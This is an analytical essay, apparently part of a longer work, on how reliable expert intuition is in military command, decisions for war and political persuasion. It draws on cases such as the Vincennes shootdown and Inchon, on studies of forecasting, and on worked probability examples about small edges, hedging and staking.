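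Klein's complaint about the theory is fair, but Collins rightly doubts his statistic. Crews had little reason to challenge airliners they had already recognised, so the figure leaves out most commercial flights. It also doesn't measure what Rogers needed to know, which was how likely the aircraft was to attack. Iranian military aircraft often flew over the Gulf and seldom attacked American ships.

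The altitude reports may also have a simpler explanation. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores whether the crew confused two aircraft. The ship's computer first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed the label to 4131 to match the one used by another American ship, the USS *Sides*. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could have called up a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds. This doesn't prove that the mix-up caused the false reports, and the official investigation never fully explained them.

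The captain of the *Sides* watched the same aircraft and decided it was no threat to his ship. He considered its path, the absence of fighter radar signals, what an F-14 could do against a ship and what had happened in the past. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner carrying pilgrims. This suggests that there were valid cues that morning and experienced people could use them. But the *Sides* was not in the gunfight, the aircraft was not heading for it, and the men gave their accounts after they knew the truth.

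Crews could not easily learn from experience to tell which aircraft were hostile. If a ship warns an aircraft and it turns away, the crew may never find out whether the pilot had meant to attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* could track an aircraft and hit it with a missile, and both of those tasks have a clear result. But each unexplained encounter could make them more confident without making them better at judging who was hostile.

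The equipment also hid a valid cue, and even a perfectly reliable cue is of no use to a decision-maker who doesn't see it. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, largely excused Rogers, which is unsurprising because Crowe headed the organisation under investigation. But he noticed that the officers had to look back and forth between displays, and he recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

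### Campaigns and the landing at Inchon

Watts draws the limit of reliable intuition just above tactics. He finds some support in an official American review of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which concluded that training had given American forces an "insurmountable warfighting edge at the tactical level" but that critical skills at the operational level were essentially untrained. He also suspects that only a minority of good tacticians can make the transition to the operational level, and he notes that the British armed forces use a four-month course to find out which officers can.

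His argument still rests mostly on the nature of the problems. He shows that campaign planners get little practice, but he does not test whether their intuitions are wrong. *The General's Intuition* (Vennesson and Huan, 2018) examines a famous case in which a general's intuition seems to have been right.

In the summer of 1950, North Korean troops drove American and South Korean forces into a corner of the peninsula around Pusan. General Douglas MacArthur wanted to land far behind enemy lines at Inchon, the port nearest to Seoul. *Inchon's Real Story* (Pasquarette, 2025) describes the port's extreme tides, narrow channels, high sea walls and high ground from which defenders could fire. MacArthur called the plan a "desperate gamble". The landing on 15 September succeeded, American forces recaptured Seoul, and the North Korean army in the south collapsed.

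Vennesson and Huan chose Inchon as a deviant case, meaning one that turned out differently from what a theory predicts. The theory is that overconfidence leads generals into bad decisions. MacArthur was very confident, had wrongly expected to hold the Philippines in 1941, and had also been too confident in his predictions about retaking Luzon in 1944–45. The theory would therefore predict a bad decision at Inchon. Vennesson and Huan reexamined the decision using Klein's recognition-primed model and concluded that MacArthur was experienced, that the environment was regular enough, and that he had been able to learn it. He had directed many amphibious landings in the Pacific during the Second World War.

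*Getting Inside the Head of War Leaders* (Vennesson, He and Adam) adapts a method psychologists use to interview experts, which Kaempf and his colleagues used with naval crews. It applies the method's questions to historical sources to work out what MacArthur noticed and how he interpreted the situation. This is a sensible way to make a vague claim about genius more precise. But researchers can't interview MacArthur, and a general who has won a famous victory has a strong incentive to describe his guess as foresight.

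The case is good evidence that a general's intuition at this level is not always worthless, but weak evidence that it is reliable. Many of the officers who doubted the plan had also experienced amphibious landings. Pasquarette suggests that memories of assaults with heavy casualties, such as Tarawa, had made them more pessimistic. If similar experience made some officers confident and others fearful, an outsider could not have known beforehand whose intuition to trust.

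MacArthur's next big decision, to drive to the Yalu River on the Chinese border, also counts against him. China entered the war and pushed the Americans back. In another paper, Vennesson tries to explain why the success at Inchon was "followed a few weeks later by the stunning failure" of that drive, according to a summary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

The results at Inchon and the Yalu are weak evidence of whether MacArthur was skilled at bold operations. Suppose there is an even chance that he had a skill that made such operations succeed 80 percent of the time, and that without it they succeeded 50 percent of the time. Success at Inchon raises the probability that he was skilled from 50 to 62 percent, and failure at the Yalu then lowers it to 39 percent.

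In MacArthur's defence, the two operations probably called for different skills. He had practised landing on hostile coasts, but he had never had to judge whether China would go to war. This would be another example of fractionated expertise. However, anyone can explain any record by deciding which tasks a general had mastered only after seeing which ones went well. Klein made the same complaint about the psychologists who studied the *Vincennes*. A fair test would cover many operations, including landings that failed and plans that cautious superiors rejected, and would classify each as familiar or unfamiliar before anyone looked at the results.

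Inchon also shows how success at one level can mislead people at another. Six days before the landing, President Truman's advisers issued a policy paper that ruled out military action north of the 38th parallel in one passage and provided for it in another. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "masterpiece of obfuscation". According to Pasquarette, the government had not worked out what to do if the landing succeeded, because most of those involved doubted that it would. After the victory, the Secretary of Defense told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in moving north, and the goal became the unification of Korea.

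The landing was evidence that MacArthur could surprise the North Korean army. It was very weak evidence of what China would do, but it made his superiors much less willing to question him. Secretary of State Dean Acheson also thought that China had no reason to feel threatened. Davitch points out in *Do Not Trust Your Gut* that Acheson was judging the American advance by American intentions, which the Chinese government could not see and had little reason to trust.

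### Decisions for war

In strategy, researchers can at least count how often states that start wars get what they want, though the answer depends heavily on what they count as success. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), looked at who won militarily. Richard Ned Lebow, in *Why Nations Fight* (2010), also asked whether the state that started the war achieved its aims. Patricia Sullivan, in *Who Wins?* (2012), studied major powers that used force against weaker states and armed groups.

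| Study | Cases | Meaning of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter and Stam | Wars from 1816 to 1987, leaving out draws | The initiator won the war | About 65% |
| Lebow | 31 wars since 1945 | The initiator defeated the enemy's armed forces | 32% |
| Lebow | The same 31 wars | The initiator achieved its aims | 26% |
| Sullivan | Major powers' operations against weaker opponents since 1945 | The major power achieved its main political aim | A little over 60% |

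The first two rows use similar definitions but give very different results, partly because they cover different periods and count draws differently. So no single figure can show how good leaders are at choosing wars.

If the two sides were equal and every war had a winner, initiators would win half the time without any skill. They should do better because they choose the opponent and the moment. The initiators Reiter and Stam studied did, though perhaps only because strong states attack weak ones. Those Lebow studied did much worse. In Sullivan's cases, the major power was far stronger almost by definition, yet it still failed nearly 40 percent of the time.

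These records may make leaders look like worse judges than they are. A government that judges its advantage correctly may get what it wants by threatening, so no war appears in the data. Wars tend to happen when the two sides disagree about who would win, so the data overrepresent misjudgments.

Sullivan's explanation for the failures fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition well. A major power can achieve some aims by force alone, such as driving an army out of a territory. Success then depends mostly on military strength, which both sides can estimate fairly well. Other aims require the enemy to change its behaviour, as when the United States tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. Strong states fail more often at these, because success depends on how much suffering the enemy will accept before giving in, which nobody can observe beforehand. Visible cues such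 as numbers of tanks and aircraft are valid for predicting the first kind of outcome but poor for predicting the second, so a leader who has learned from the first kind of war may carry the wrong intuition into the second.

Overconfidence probably makes this worse. In an experiment published in 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues asked volunteers to play the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. The players first predicted how well they would do compared with the others. On average they expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. The players were not heads of government, and an aggressive person may be both more confident and more willing to attack without one causing the other. But the national security officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were badly overconfident too.

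Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an unusually public test of military experts. In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien reviewed what prominent Western analysts had written beforehand. They found that the analysts had greatly overrated Russia's armed forces and underrated Ukraine's, and that most had expected a quick Russian victory. In early February, the most senior American general reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Vladimir Putin evidently expected a quick victory too.

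Cohen and O'Brien blame the analysts for relying on Russia's equipment and official reforms while paying little attention to leadership, morale and Ukraine. Their review is limited because they chose the statements after they knew the outcome, and most of the analysts had not given probabilities that anyone could score. The analysts also read one another's work and used the same evidence, so their shared mistake is closer to one wrong forecast than to dozens.

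American intelligence agencies did much better at judging whether Russia would invade. They warned publicly for months that it might, while many people in Europe and Ukraine doubted it. Field hospitals, blood supplies and more than 100,000 troops near a border are harder to hide than the condition of an army's tyres or its soldiers' willingness to fight, which sometimes even its own commanders don't know.

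### Where intuition in war deserves trust

Some tactical tasks can meet both conditions, and where armed forces have met them, the skill is real. I would trust a Topgun graduate's intuition about when to turn more than a ship captain's intuition about whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile, because only the pilot has had thousands of chances to learn whether such intuitions were right.

Generals' skill in planning campaigns is unproven. Some parts of a campaign are regular enough to learn, such as tides, distances and the rate at which an army uses fuel, and a general with MacArthur's experience may have sound intuitions about them. But few generals plan enough campaigns to learn to predict how a whole one will turn out, so their superiors should keep questioning their plans even after a triumph.

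There is little reason to trust leaders' intuition about whether to go to war. The results depend on what another government and its people will endure, which leaders cannot see, and hardly any leader starts enough wars to learn from the mistakes. The record suggests that a leader's confidence in a quick victory should count for very little. It does not show that leaders would do better by following a formula, or that every failed war was a bad decision at the time.

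## Politics: persuasion, reading the public and bargaining

Few leaders ever decide whether to start a war, but politicians and their advisers spend much of their time trying to persuade voters, working out what voters want and making deals with other politicians. They do these things often enough that they could learn from experience. Whether they do depends, as in war, on how reliable the cues are and how good the feedback is.

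### Predicting which messages persuade

Campaigns pay consultants for their sense of what will move voters. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested whether political professionals have that sense in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). They collected 172 written messages that advocacy groups and politicians had used for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. One message was that 66 percent of Americans wanted marijuana to be legal. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none, then asked for their opinions (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). They compared the two groups to measure how far each message had moved opinion.

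The researchers then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages would work. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and 91 percent said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how many minds the messages would change, but once the researchers had allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither highly experienced practitioners nor those who considered themselves experts on the issue had an advantage.

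This is strong evidence because the samples were large and the predictions concerned a task that most of these people did for a living. One limit is that the experiment produced about 390 observations per message, so its estimates for single messages were rough, which tends to make any judge look less accurate. But the practitioners made 22,763 predictions, so a large advantage over the public should still have shown. The practitioners also leaned Democratic, with 72 percent Democrats and 11 percent Republicans, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

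A more important limit is that professionals had already chosen all 172 messages. Any message they thought hopeless had probably never reached the public, so the practitioners ranked only messages that professionals had considered usable. The study therefore shows that a consultant's preference for one professional message over another is worth very little, but not that a random voter could write a campaign's messages as well as a consultant could.

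Other studies have found some expertise in closely related tasks. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the effects. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, compared forecasts of which methods would strengthen Americans' support for democracy. Academics were better at identifying the methods that failed, and practitioners at identifying those that worked. This could be partly because practitioners are more optimistic, since anyone who predicts success more often will miss fewer successes. Still, these results suggest that persuasion is partly predictable,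 and that experts may do better when the options differ more.

Campaign staff cannot easily learn from experience which of two messages works better. Suppose 50 percent of voters support a policy after reading one message and 52 percent after reading another. By the statistical standards used earlier for commanders, a campaign would need to test each message on about 7,700 people to detect the difference reliably. No consultant could notice it from conversations with voters. The election result will not reveal it either, because the result also reflects the candidates, the economy and everything else the campaign did.

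The cues may also be weak. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ones worked, and how useful they were varied with the context. A consultant who correctly learned what worked in one election could therefore be wrong in the next.

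Experiments can provide the missing feedback, at least for the campaign that runs them. Working America, which sends canvassers to voters' homes, used early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. According to Kalla and Broockman, choosing voters this way in one state gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them on the basis of polls, past experience and intuition. The comparison directly tests intuition against measurement, though one state is a small basis for a general estimate. Many campaigns still rely on intuition. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* notes that only 53 percent of the practitioners Broockman and his colleagues surveyed said they often used rigorous testing.

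### What politicians think their voters want

Politicians have good reason to know what their own constituents think, since their jobs depend on it. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) gathered 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked what share of the people in each politician's district supported particular policies, and compared 11,803 answers with estimates of district opinion from a large national survey. Most of their evidence comes from the 2014 survey of state legislators and candidates for state legislatures, about a fifth of whom replied.

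Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so. On some issues, including gun control, the error exceeded 20 percentage points. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. Politicians in closely contested districts made the same kind of mistake, although they had the most to lose from it.

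Broockman and Skovron found a strong correlation between what constituents wanted and what these politicians thought they wanted. But a correlation can be high even if every estimate is wrong. Suppose support for a gun law is 45, 55, 65 and 75 percent in four districts, and their representatives guess 25, 35, 45 and 55 percent. The correlation is perfect, but the representatives of the second and third districts wrongly believe that most of their constituents oppose the law. In forecasting terms, the politicians had good discrimination but poor calibration.

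The likely cause is which citizens politicians hear from. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say that they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives to express an opinion, and they were especially likely to contact politicians of their own party. In earlier decades, when the imbalance was smaller, politicians do not seem to have had the same bias. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the description of a wicked environment very well. A legislator who reads letters and holds meetings every week gets plenty of information from real constituents and may become more confident with every letter, but cannot tell from the letters how the people who write differ from those who don't.

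Elections do not correct the error quickly. A legislator in a safe seat will probably win whatever she believes about gun control, and one who loses a close race can blame the economy or an unpopular president. An opinion poll would be much better feedback, and Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll changed how legislators voted.

Researchers have found similar errors outside the United States. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2022) asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate public support for various policies. They compared more than 10,000 estimates with actual opinion and concluded that politicians were "quite inaccurate". The politicians did not do significantly better than ordinary citizens. Pilet et al. (2023) also found the conservative bias in those four countries and called it a "widespread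 regularity". The two teams overlap and studied the same countries, so their results are not independent.

Advisers do not reliably correct these mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018) found that congressional aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views of public opinion. A researcher interviewed by the Niskanen Center had found that unelected elites also tended to assume that people agreed with them, but had found less sign of a general conservative bias. The direction of the error may therefore depend on the country, the period and the kind of elite, even if large errors are common everywhere.

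### Predicting what the other side will do

Bargainers have to anticipate how the other side will respond. Green and Armstrong, in *The Ombudsman* (2007), tested how well people can do this from a written account. They collected 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by novices of the decisions that parties would make in eight real conflicts. The conflicts included a disguised version of a 1970s dispute between Iraq and Syria, and a dispute between football players and management. Experts were right in 32 percent of cases and students in 29 percent, while guessing would have been right in 28 percent, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

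With 106 forecasts, luck alone would often produce a gap of four points between experts and chance. The small number of conflicts matters even more, because a description that misleads one expert will probably mislead others. The study is therefore closer to eight tests than to 106, and a different eight conflicts might have given noticeably different figures.

The disguise also kept regional experts from using much of what they know. A specialist on Iraq and Syria would normally draw on knowledge of the two governments and their leaders' past behaviour. Green and Armstrong had good reason to withhold this, because anyone who recognised the dispute might remember how it ended. But they therefore tested general expertise in conflict, and specialists might do better in disputes they know well. Tetlock's forecasters worked without such a disguise, and the specialists among them still gained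 little from forecasting in their own field.

Role-playing produced much better forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, report that when groups of novices played the parties in nine conflicts and interacted in those roles, they reached the same decision as the real parties 60 percent of the time. Simply thinking about each party's role helped very little. One plausible reason is that each side's choices depend on how the other has just responded. A solitary forecaster has to imagine the whole exchange, while people acting it out only have to react to what the other side has just done.

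If the 60 percent figure is reliable, the unpredictability of conflict does not fully explain the experts' failure. The role players were novices working from written descriptions, so those descriptions must have contained useful information that the experts failed to use. A role-play is a rough simulation of a negotiation. But nine conflicts is a small sample, and the same two researchers promoted and tested the method. A fair replication would have other people choose the conflicts and write the roles, preferably before anyone knows the outcome. It would also compare the role-playing groups with experts who had as much time to discuss each case, since some of the improvement may come from working in a group.

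### Experienced elites in strategic games

Negotiators can make an offer, see the response and adjust, so they do not have to predict everything from a page of description. Economists study this kind of interaction with simple games, which provide some evidence that experienced people are more skilled.

Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (2013), reviewed experiments comparing experienced elites with students and other novices. One measure, the k-level, is the number of steps a player thinks ahead about other players' reasoning. In one common game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who assumes the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 chooses 22, and another step leads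 to about 15. If everyone reasons this way without limit, and expects everyone else to, they all choose 0.

Choosing 0 can be a mistake. If everyone else in a large group picks 33, the player who picks 22 wins. Skill in the game therefore includes judging how far the other players will reason, as well as following a long chain of reasoning.

In an experiment at the California Institute of Technology, researchers compared undergraduates, doctoral students in economics, university trustees and 20 business leaders. People with strong training in game theory reasoned roughly one step further, which is better evidence that training improves this kind of reasoning than that high office does. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues also tested American business and political decision-makers, and found that they had higher k-levels than ordinary samples. Most of the difference arose because hardly any of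 the elites ignored the other players' reasoning altogether. That is useful in politics, but it does not show that many of them were unusually deep strategists.

Players can learn in these games when they see the results quickly. In games with several rounds, about a fifth of players find the best strategy at first, and about two thirds find it after repeated play. Experience outside the laboratory can help too. When researchers in China created a game that imitated the dealings between firms and central planners, experienced managers played more strategically than students, especially in the decisions most like those they made at work. But such skill does not transfer far. Go champions only slightly outperform novices at a related game on the same board.

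Experienced people may also cooperate more, though it depends on whom they are dealing with. In one experiment, Swiss airline pilots and university students could send money to a partner, who received more than was sent and decided how much to return. Pilots sent more to other pilots than students sent to one another, and they got more back. They were less trusting when their partner was a student. Similarly, a diplomat may do better with colleagues who share the same habits than with strangers who don't.

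These experiments used small games with known rules and payoffs, and few of the players were senior politicians. Elites may have been better strategists before they gained any experience, which could be how they became elites. Experience can also bring overconfidence. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 5,000 experts in many fields, who tended to be too confident in the precision of their own estimates.

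### Experience in foreign policy

Hafner-Burton and her colleagues use two crises with North Korea to illustrate the value of experience. In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium. Most of President George W. Bush's senior advisers had paid little attention to the country before then. When North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, many of the same people were still in government. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues argue that the more experienced team was better at showing its resolve, although its approach was less aggressive.

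The comparison, which they offer as an illustration, is weak. They count officials as experienced if they had dealt with one previous crisis, which is very little practice. The war in Iraq had also gone badly in the meantime. They reply that weariness with Iraq would explain why the government became less belligerent, but not why it negotiated more. But a government that cannot take on another war has an obvious reason to negotiate. The later team had also failed to prevent the nuclear test, so it is unclear whether its signals achieved much.

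*No Substitute for Experience* (2017) compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same advisers served two different presidents. It attributes much of the difference between the wars to the presidents' own experience. George H. W. Bush had long experience of foreign policy, so he knew what questions to ask and could tell when information was missing. George W. Bush had little, and could not easily restrain experienced but overconfident advisers. On this account, an adviser's experience can be valuable or dangerous, depending on whether the leader knows enough to question the adviser.

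The argument is plausible, but driving an army out of Kuwait was easier than replacing Iraq's government, and the elder Bush might have failed at the second task too. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the president's skill from that of the task's difficulty.

### Counting votes and making deals

Some of a politician's daily work seems much better suited to learning, though direct evidence is thin and the case for skill rests mainly on the two conditions. A party whip, the legislator who counts and gathers votes for the leadership, may estimate how the same few hundred colleagues will vote on bill after bill. The cues include what each member says, how they have voted before and what their district wants. After each vote, the whip can see from the roll call which members they misjudged. Much of a whip's accuracy comes from asking people, but the whip can also learn from experience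 which members promise their votes only to be polite.

In March 2017 Republican leaders in the US House withdrew a bill to replace much of President Obama's health care law because they did not have enough votes. They tried again in May, and the bill passed by 217 votes to 213. The May roll call gave the leaders a clear check on their estimate of support within hours. They got no such check in March because a cancelled vote produces no roll call, so even party vote counters miss some of their feedback.

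Face-to-face bargaining also gives quick feedback, because an offer succeeds or fails, often on the same day. Negotiators learn whether the other side keeps its word, though not whether it would have accepted less. The leader of a governing coalition sees the partners constantly, hears their complaints early and finds out within days whether a concession has calmed them. Such leaders can become good at managing ordinary disputes, but they have less chance to learn which dispute will bring the government down, because governments fall only a few times in a leader's career.

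Dealing repeatedly with the same people also makes their words more reliable as cues. Legislators have a reason to be honest with a whip because they will need the whip's help again. In an international crisis, both sides have a reason to exaggerate their strength, and Hafner-Burton and her colleagues note that standard models of such bargaining treat talk as uninformative when the speaker risks nothing by it. Foreign leaders may meet only once or twice, and it can take years to discover whether one of them was sincere. Campaign strategists have a different problem, because they get one election result for hundreds of decisions.

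Fractionated expertise is therefore a particular danger in politics, because people often reach high office by doing well at tasks that give good feedback and then have to perform tasks that don't. Neville Chamberlain had spent nearly twenty years in the British Parliament when he first met Adolf Hitler in September 1938. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied upon once he had given his word, but six months later German troops occupied Prague.

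## Poor prediction is not the same as poor strategy

Chamberlain misjudged Hitler, and a bad policy followed. Cases like this encourage people to reason from the poor forecasts of experts and officials to the conclusion that humans are poor strategists. The argument needs four premises:

1. The people who make strategy predict political and military events poorly.
2. Anyone who predicts events poorly cannot tell which action will work best.
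3. Strategists act on the same kind of judgement that researchers have scored.
4. Someone who usually misses the best action is a poor strategist.

The evidence on forecasts supports the premise that prediction is poor, at least for officials' first impressions and most experts' forecasts years ahead. The other three premises are weaker.

### Two excellent poker players

Suppose two of the world's best poker players, equal in skill, play each other every night. A forecaster who knew everything about both players, but not the cards, could do no better than give each player a 50 percent chance every night, for a Brier score of 0.25. If a beginner replaced one of them, the forecasts would improve even though the standard of play had fallen.

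Unpredictable results therefore do not show whether the players are skilled. Two equal beginners would each win on about half the nights, just as two equal experts would. To tell the two pairs apart, an observer would have to watch them play against other people.

Wars and elections between well-matched rivals are hard to predict because the rivals' skills cancel out. This explains only some of the experts' failed predictions, though. The experts Tetlock studied also did badly on questions such as economic growth, where there was no opponent to cancel out anyone's skill.

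A poker player has to predict which action will make more money, but the prediction can be rough. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the opponent makes a final bet of $50. Calling costs $50 and wins $150 if the player has the better hand, so it pays on average whenever his chance of winning is above 25 percent. If he thinks his chance is 40 percent and it is really 30, his forecast is poor but calling is still the right decision, and he gains $10 on average. If his chance is really 15 percent, the same call loses $20 on average.

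A forecasting error does harm only when it changes the decision. A government deciding whether to take a cheap precaution can misjudge the danger badly and still make the right choice. It has much less room for error when it considers an action that makes sense only if success is almost certain, and overconfidence does the most damage in such cases.

### Better than the enemy, far from the best

Absolute competence is how close a strategist comes to the best possible choice. Decision theorists measure the shortfall as regret, which here means the expected value of the best available action, given what the strategist could have known, minus the expected value of the action chosen. Relative competence is how often one strategist does better than another with similar resources.

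A chess player can be very far from the best possible play and still reliably beat a weaker opponent. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A club player rated 1400 should score about 76 percent against one rated 1200, a clear and lasting advantage. Against someone with the record human rating of 2882, the same 1400 player would score about one point in 5,000 games.

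Poor forecasting is mostly evidence that strategists lack skill in absolute terms, not that they are no better than their rivals. If neither government can see two years ahead, both will miss the best policy, but their shared ignorance gives neither an advantage. A slightly better understanding of supply, or of what an ally will tolerate, could then decide the result.

In war, however, playing better than the enemy may not be enough, because two states can both lose, as two chess players cannot. The Austro-Hungarian, German and Russian monarchies all went to war in 1914, and none of them survived it. If strategic competence means advancing one's own aims, a leader who outplays a rival but ruins his own country has failed. High regret on both sides therefore matters, even though a record of wins and losses does not measure it.

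### How small edges add up

Even a slight advantage in skill over an opponent can matter. Suppose a strategist has a 55 percent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests. She can expect to win 55.55 on average, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. She needs 51 wins for a majority, and the boundary between 50 and 51 is about one standard deviation below that average, so she has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of the contests.

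| Number of contests | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% |

This calculation depends heavily on the contests being independent. Suppose instead that her whole campaign rests on one assumption, such as that the enemy's troops will not fight hard. She wins 65 percent of the contests if the assumption is true and 45 percent if it is false. If it is equally likely to be true or false, she still wins 55 percent on average. But her chance of winning most of the 101 contests falls from 84 percent to about 58 percent, hardly better than her 55 percent chance of winning a single contest.

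A long war contains thousands of engagements, so a small tactical advantage can add up, and better training probably helps in this way. But the engagements depend on the same plan, supply system and beliefs about the enemy, so an error in any of these affects them all at once. The decision to start the war is more like a single engagement. Most leaders make it once or never, so a president with a 55 percent chance of being right is nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

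A political career contains both kinds of contest. A legislator may make hundreds of deals, and doing slightly better in each can give her far more influence than her colleagues. But she faces few elections, and losing one can end her career. A politician with a 55 percent chance of winning each of five elections has only a 5 percent chance of winning them all, compared with 3 percent for someone with even chances, so her advantage will seldom decide whether she lasts.

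### Acting well without foresight

Some good strategies require very little prediction. Suppose a commander has one reserve division and two ports to defend. The division would prevent 100 units of damage if he sent it early to the port the enemy attacks, and none if he sent it to the other. If it waits between the ports, it will arrive late but prevent 70 units whichever port the enemy attacks. A commander with no idea which port that will be prevents 50 units on average by guessing and 70 by waiting. He should commit the division early only if he has more than a 70 percent chance of choosing the right port.

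The commander does have to know how uncertain he is. If he felt 90 percent sure of one port, but was as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's surveys, he would be right only about 57 percent of the time. He would send the division there and prevent 57 units on average, when he could have prevented 70. Hedging can make up for poor discrimination, but an overconfident commander will not see the need for it.

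Results also depend on how much is staked on each prediction. Suppose two gamblers each win 56 of 101 even-money bets, about what they should expect with a 55 percent chance of winning each bet. One always stakes 10 percent of her money and finishes with about 1.8 times what she started with. The other always stakes 30 percent and finishes with about a quarter of what she started with. They picked winners equally well, but the second lost money because she staked too much on each bet. A state that risks its whole army on each good opportunity can lose a war in the same way.

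A strategist can also begin with the wrong plan and change it. George Washington won only three of his nine engagements with the British in an eight-year war, according to The New Criterion's *Recovering Washington*. In a lecture, *How George Washington Defeated the British Empire*, the military historian Thomas Ricks argues that Washington's instinct was to attack, but he came to understand that battles would not win this war. On this account, Washington's skill was in recognizing his mistake while he still had an army, and he changed his strategy when the British did not.

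Changing course works only if the first mistake leaves enough resources to try something else, and if someone willing to act learns of the failure. Flexibility also carries risks. An ally may not believe a promise from a government that keeps all its options open, and an enemy may attack while a commander waits for better information. Hedging can therefore only partly replace foresight, and it works best when waiting does little harm.

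### From first impression to decision

The first impressions that Friedman scored are only one input to a real decision. A government whose first impressions are poor may still make a good decision, because it can collect evidence, consider several explanations and ask someone to argue the other side.

Deliberation does not necessarily correct poor judgement either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reviews research in which first impressions anchored later judgements and individual biases persisted when people decided in groups. People with diverse views can correct one another, but groups whose members already agree may become more extreme.

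The record of formal intelligence work is also mixed. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' joint assessments. The early judgements were very overconfident, but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by American analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

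The people who make the biggest decisions may also deliberate the least carefully. Junior analysts commonly use structured techniques for comparing hypotheses, but Friedman says it would be highly unusual for the most senior officials to do so. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, before which senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

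Watts, who thinks strategy depends more on reasoning than on intuition, wanted to give the work to people chosen for it. He suggested a small group with few other duties and direct access to the president, perhaps modelled on Eisenhower's Planning Board. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on a president willing to listen, and Watts offered no test of whether such a group would make better choices.

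### Betts's ten doubts about strategy

So far the argument has assumed that a good plan makes a desired result more likely. The political scientist Richard Betts examined that assumption directly. Betts (2000), in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and responds to ten reasons for thinking that such plans do not work:

1. Nobody can tell beforehand which risks are reasonable, so historians mistake lucky gamblers for geniuses.
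2. War is too complex and too exposed to accident for results to follow plans.
3. Leaders may fight for personal motives that they do not recognise.
4. The human mind cannot follow all the links between military means and political ends.
5. An enemy from another culture may misread an attack that was meant as a message.
6. Delays and mishaps spoil operations that depend on exact timing or a carefully measured amount of force.
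7. Military organisations replace the political aim with goals and routines of their own.
8. The fighting changes the policy that it was supposed to serve.
9. Democratic politics makes it hard to follow one plan consistently.
10. Leaders compromise between two strategies and lose the advantages of both.

The doubt about luck is the closest to the argument from bad forecasts. Winston Churchill's decision to fight on after the fall of France in 1940 looks wise because Britain ended on the winning side, but he could not have known that the Soviet Union and the United States would be fighting beside it by the end of 1941. It is fairer to judge a choice by whether it made sense given the odds and the stakes at the time. A long shot may be reasonable if the alternative is domination by Nazi Germany but foolish if it is an awkward peace. By this standard, a strategy can be good even when nobody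 could predict its outcome, but good strategies are much harder to recognise because historians rarely agree about what the odds were.

Betts responds to the doubt about complexity by arguing that war is not always chaotic. Small accidents sometimes change a whole war, but sometimes a much stronger army wins despite many accidents. The doubts about culture and friction apply mostly to coercion, in which one side uses limited force to persuade the other to give in. They apply less to driving an army out of a territory, which can succeed even if the enemy misunderstands every message. This fits Sullivan's finding that strong states fail more often when success depends on the enemy choosing to change its behaviour.

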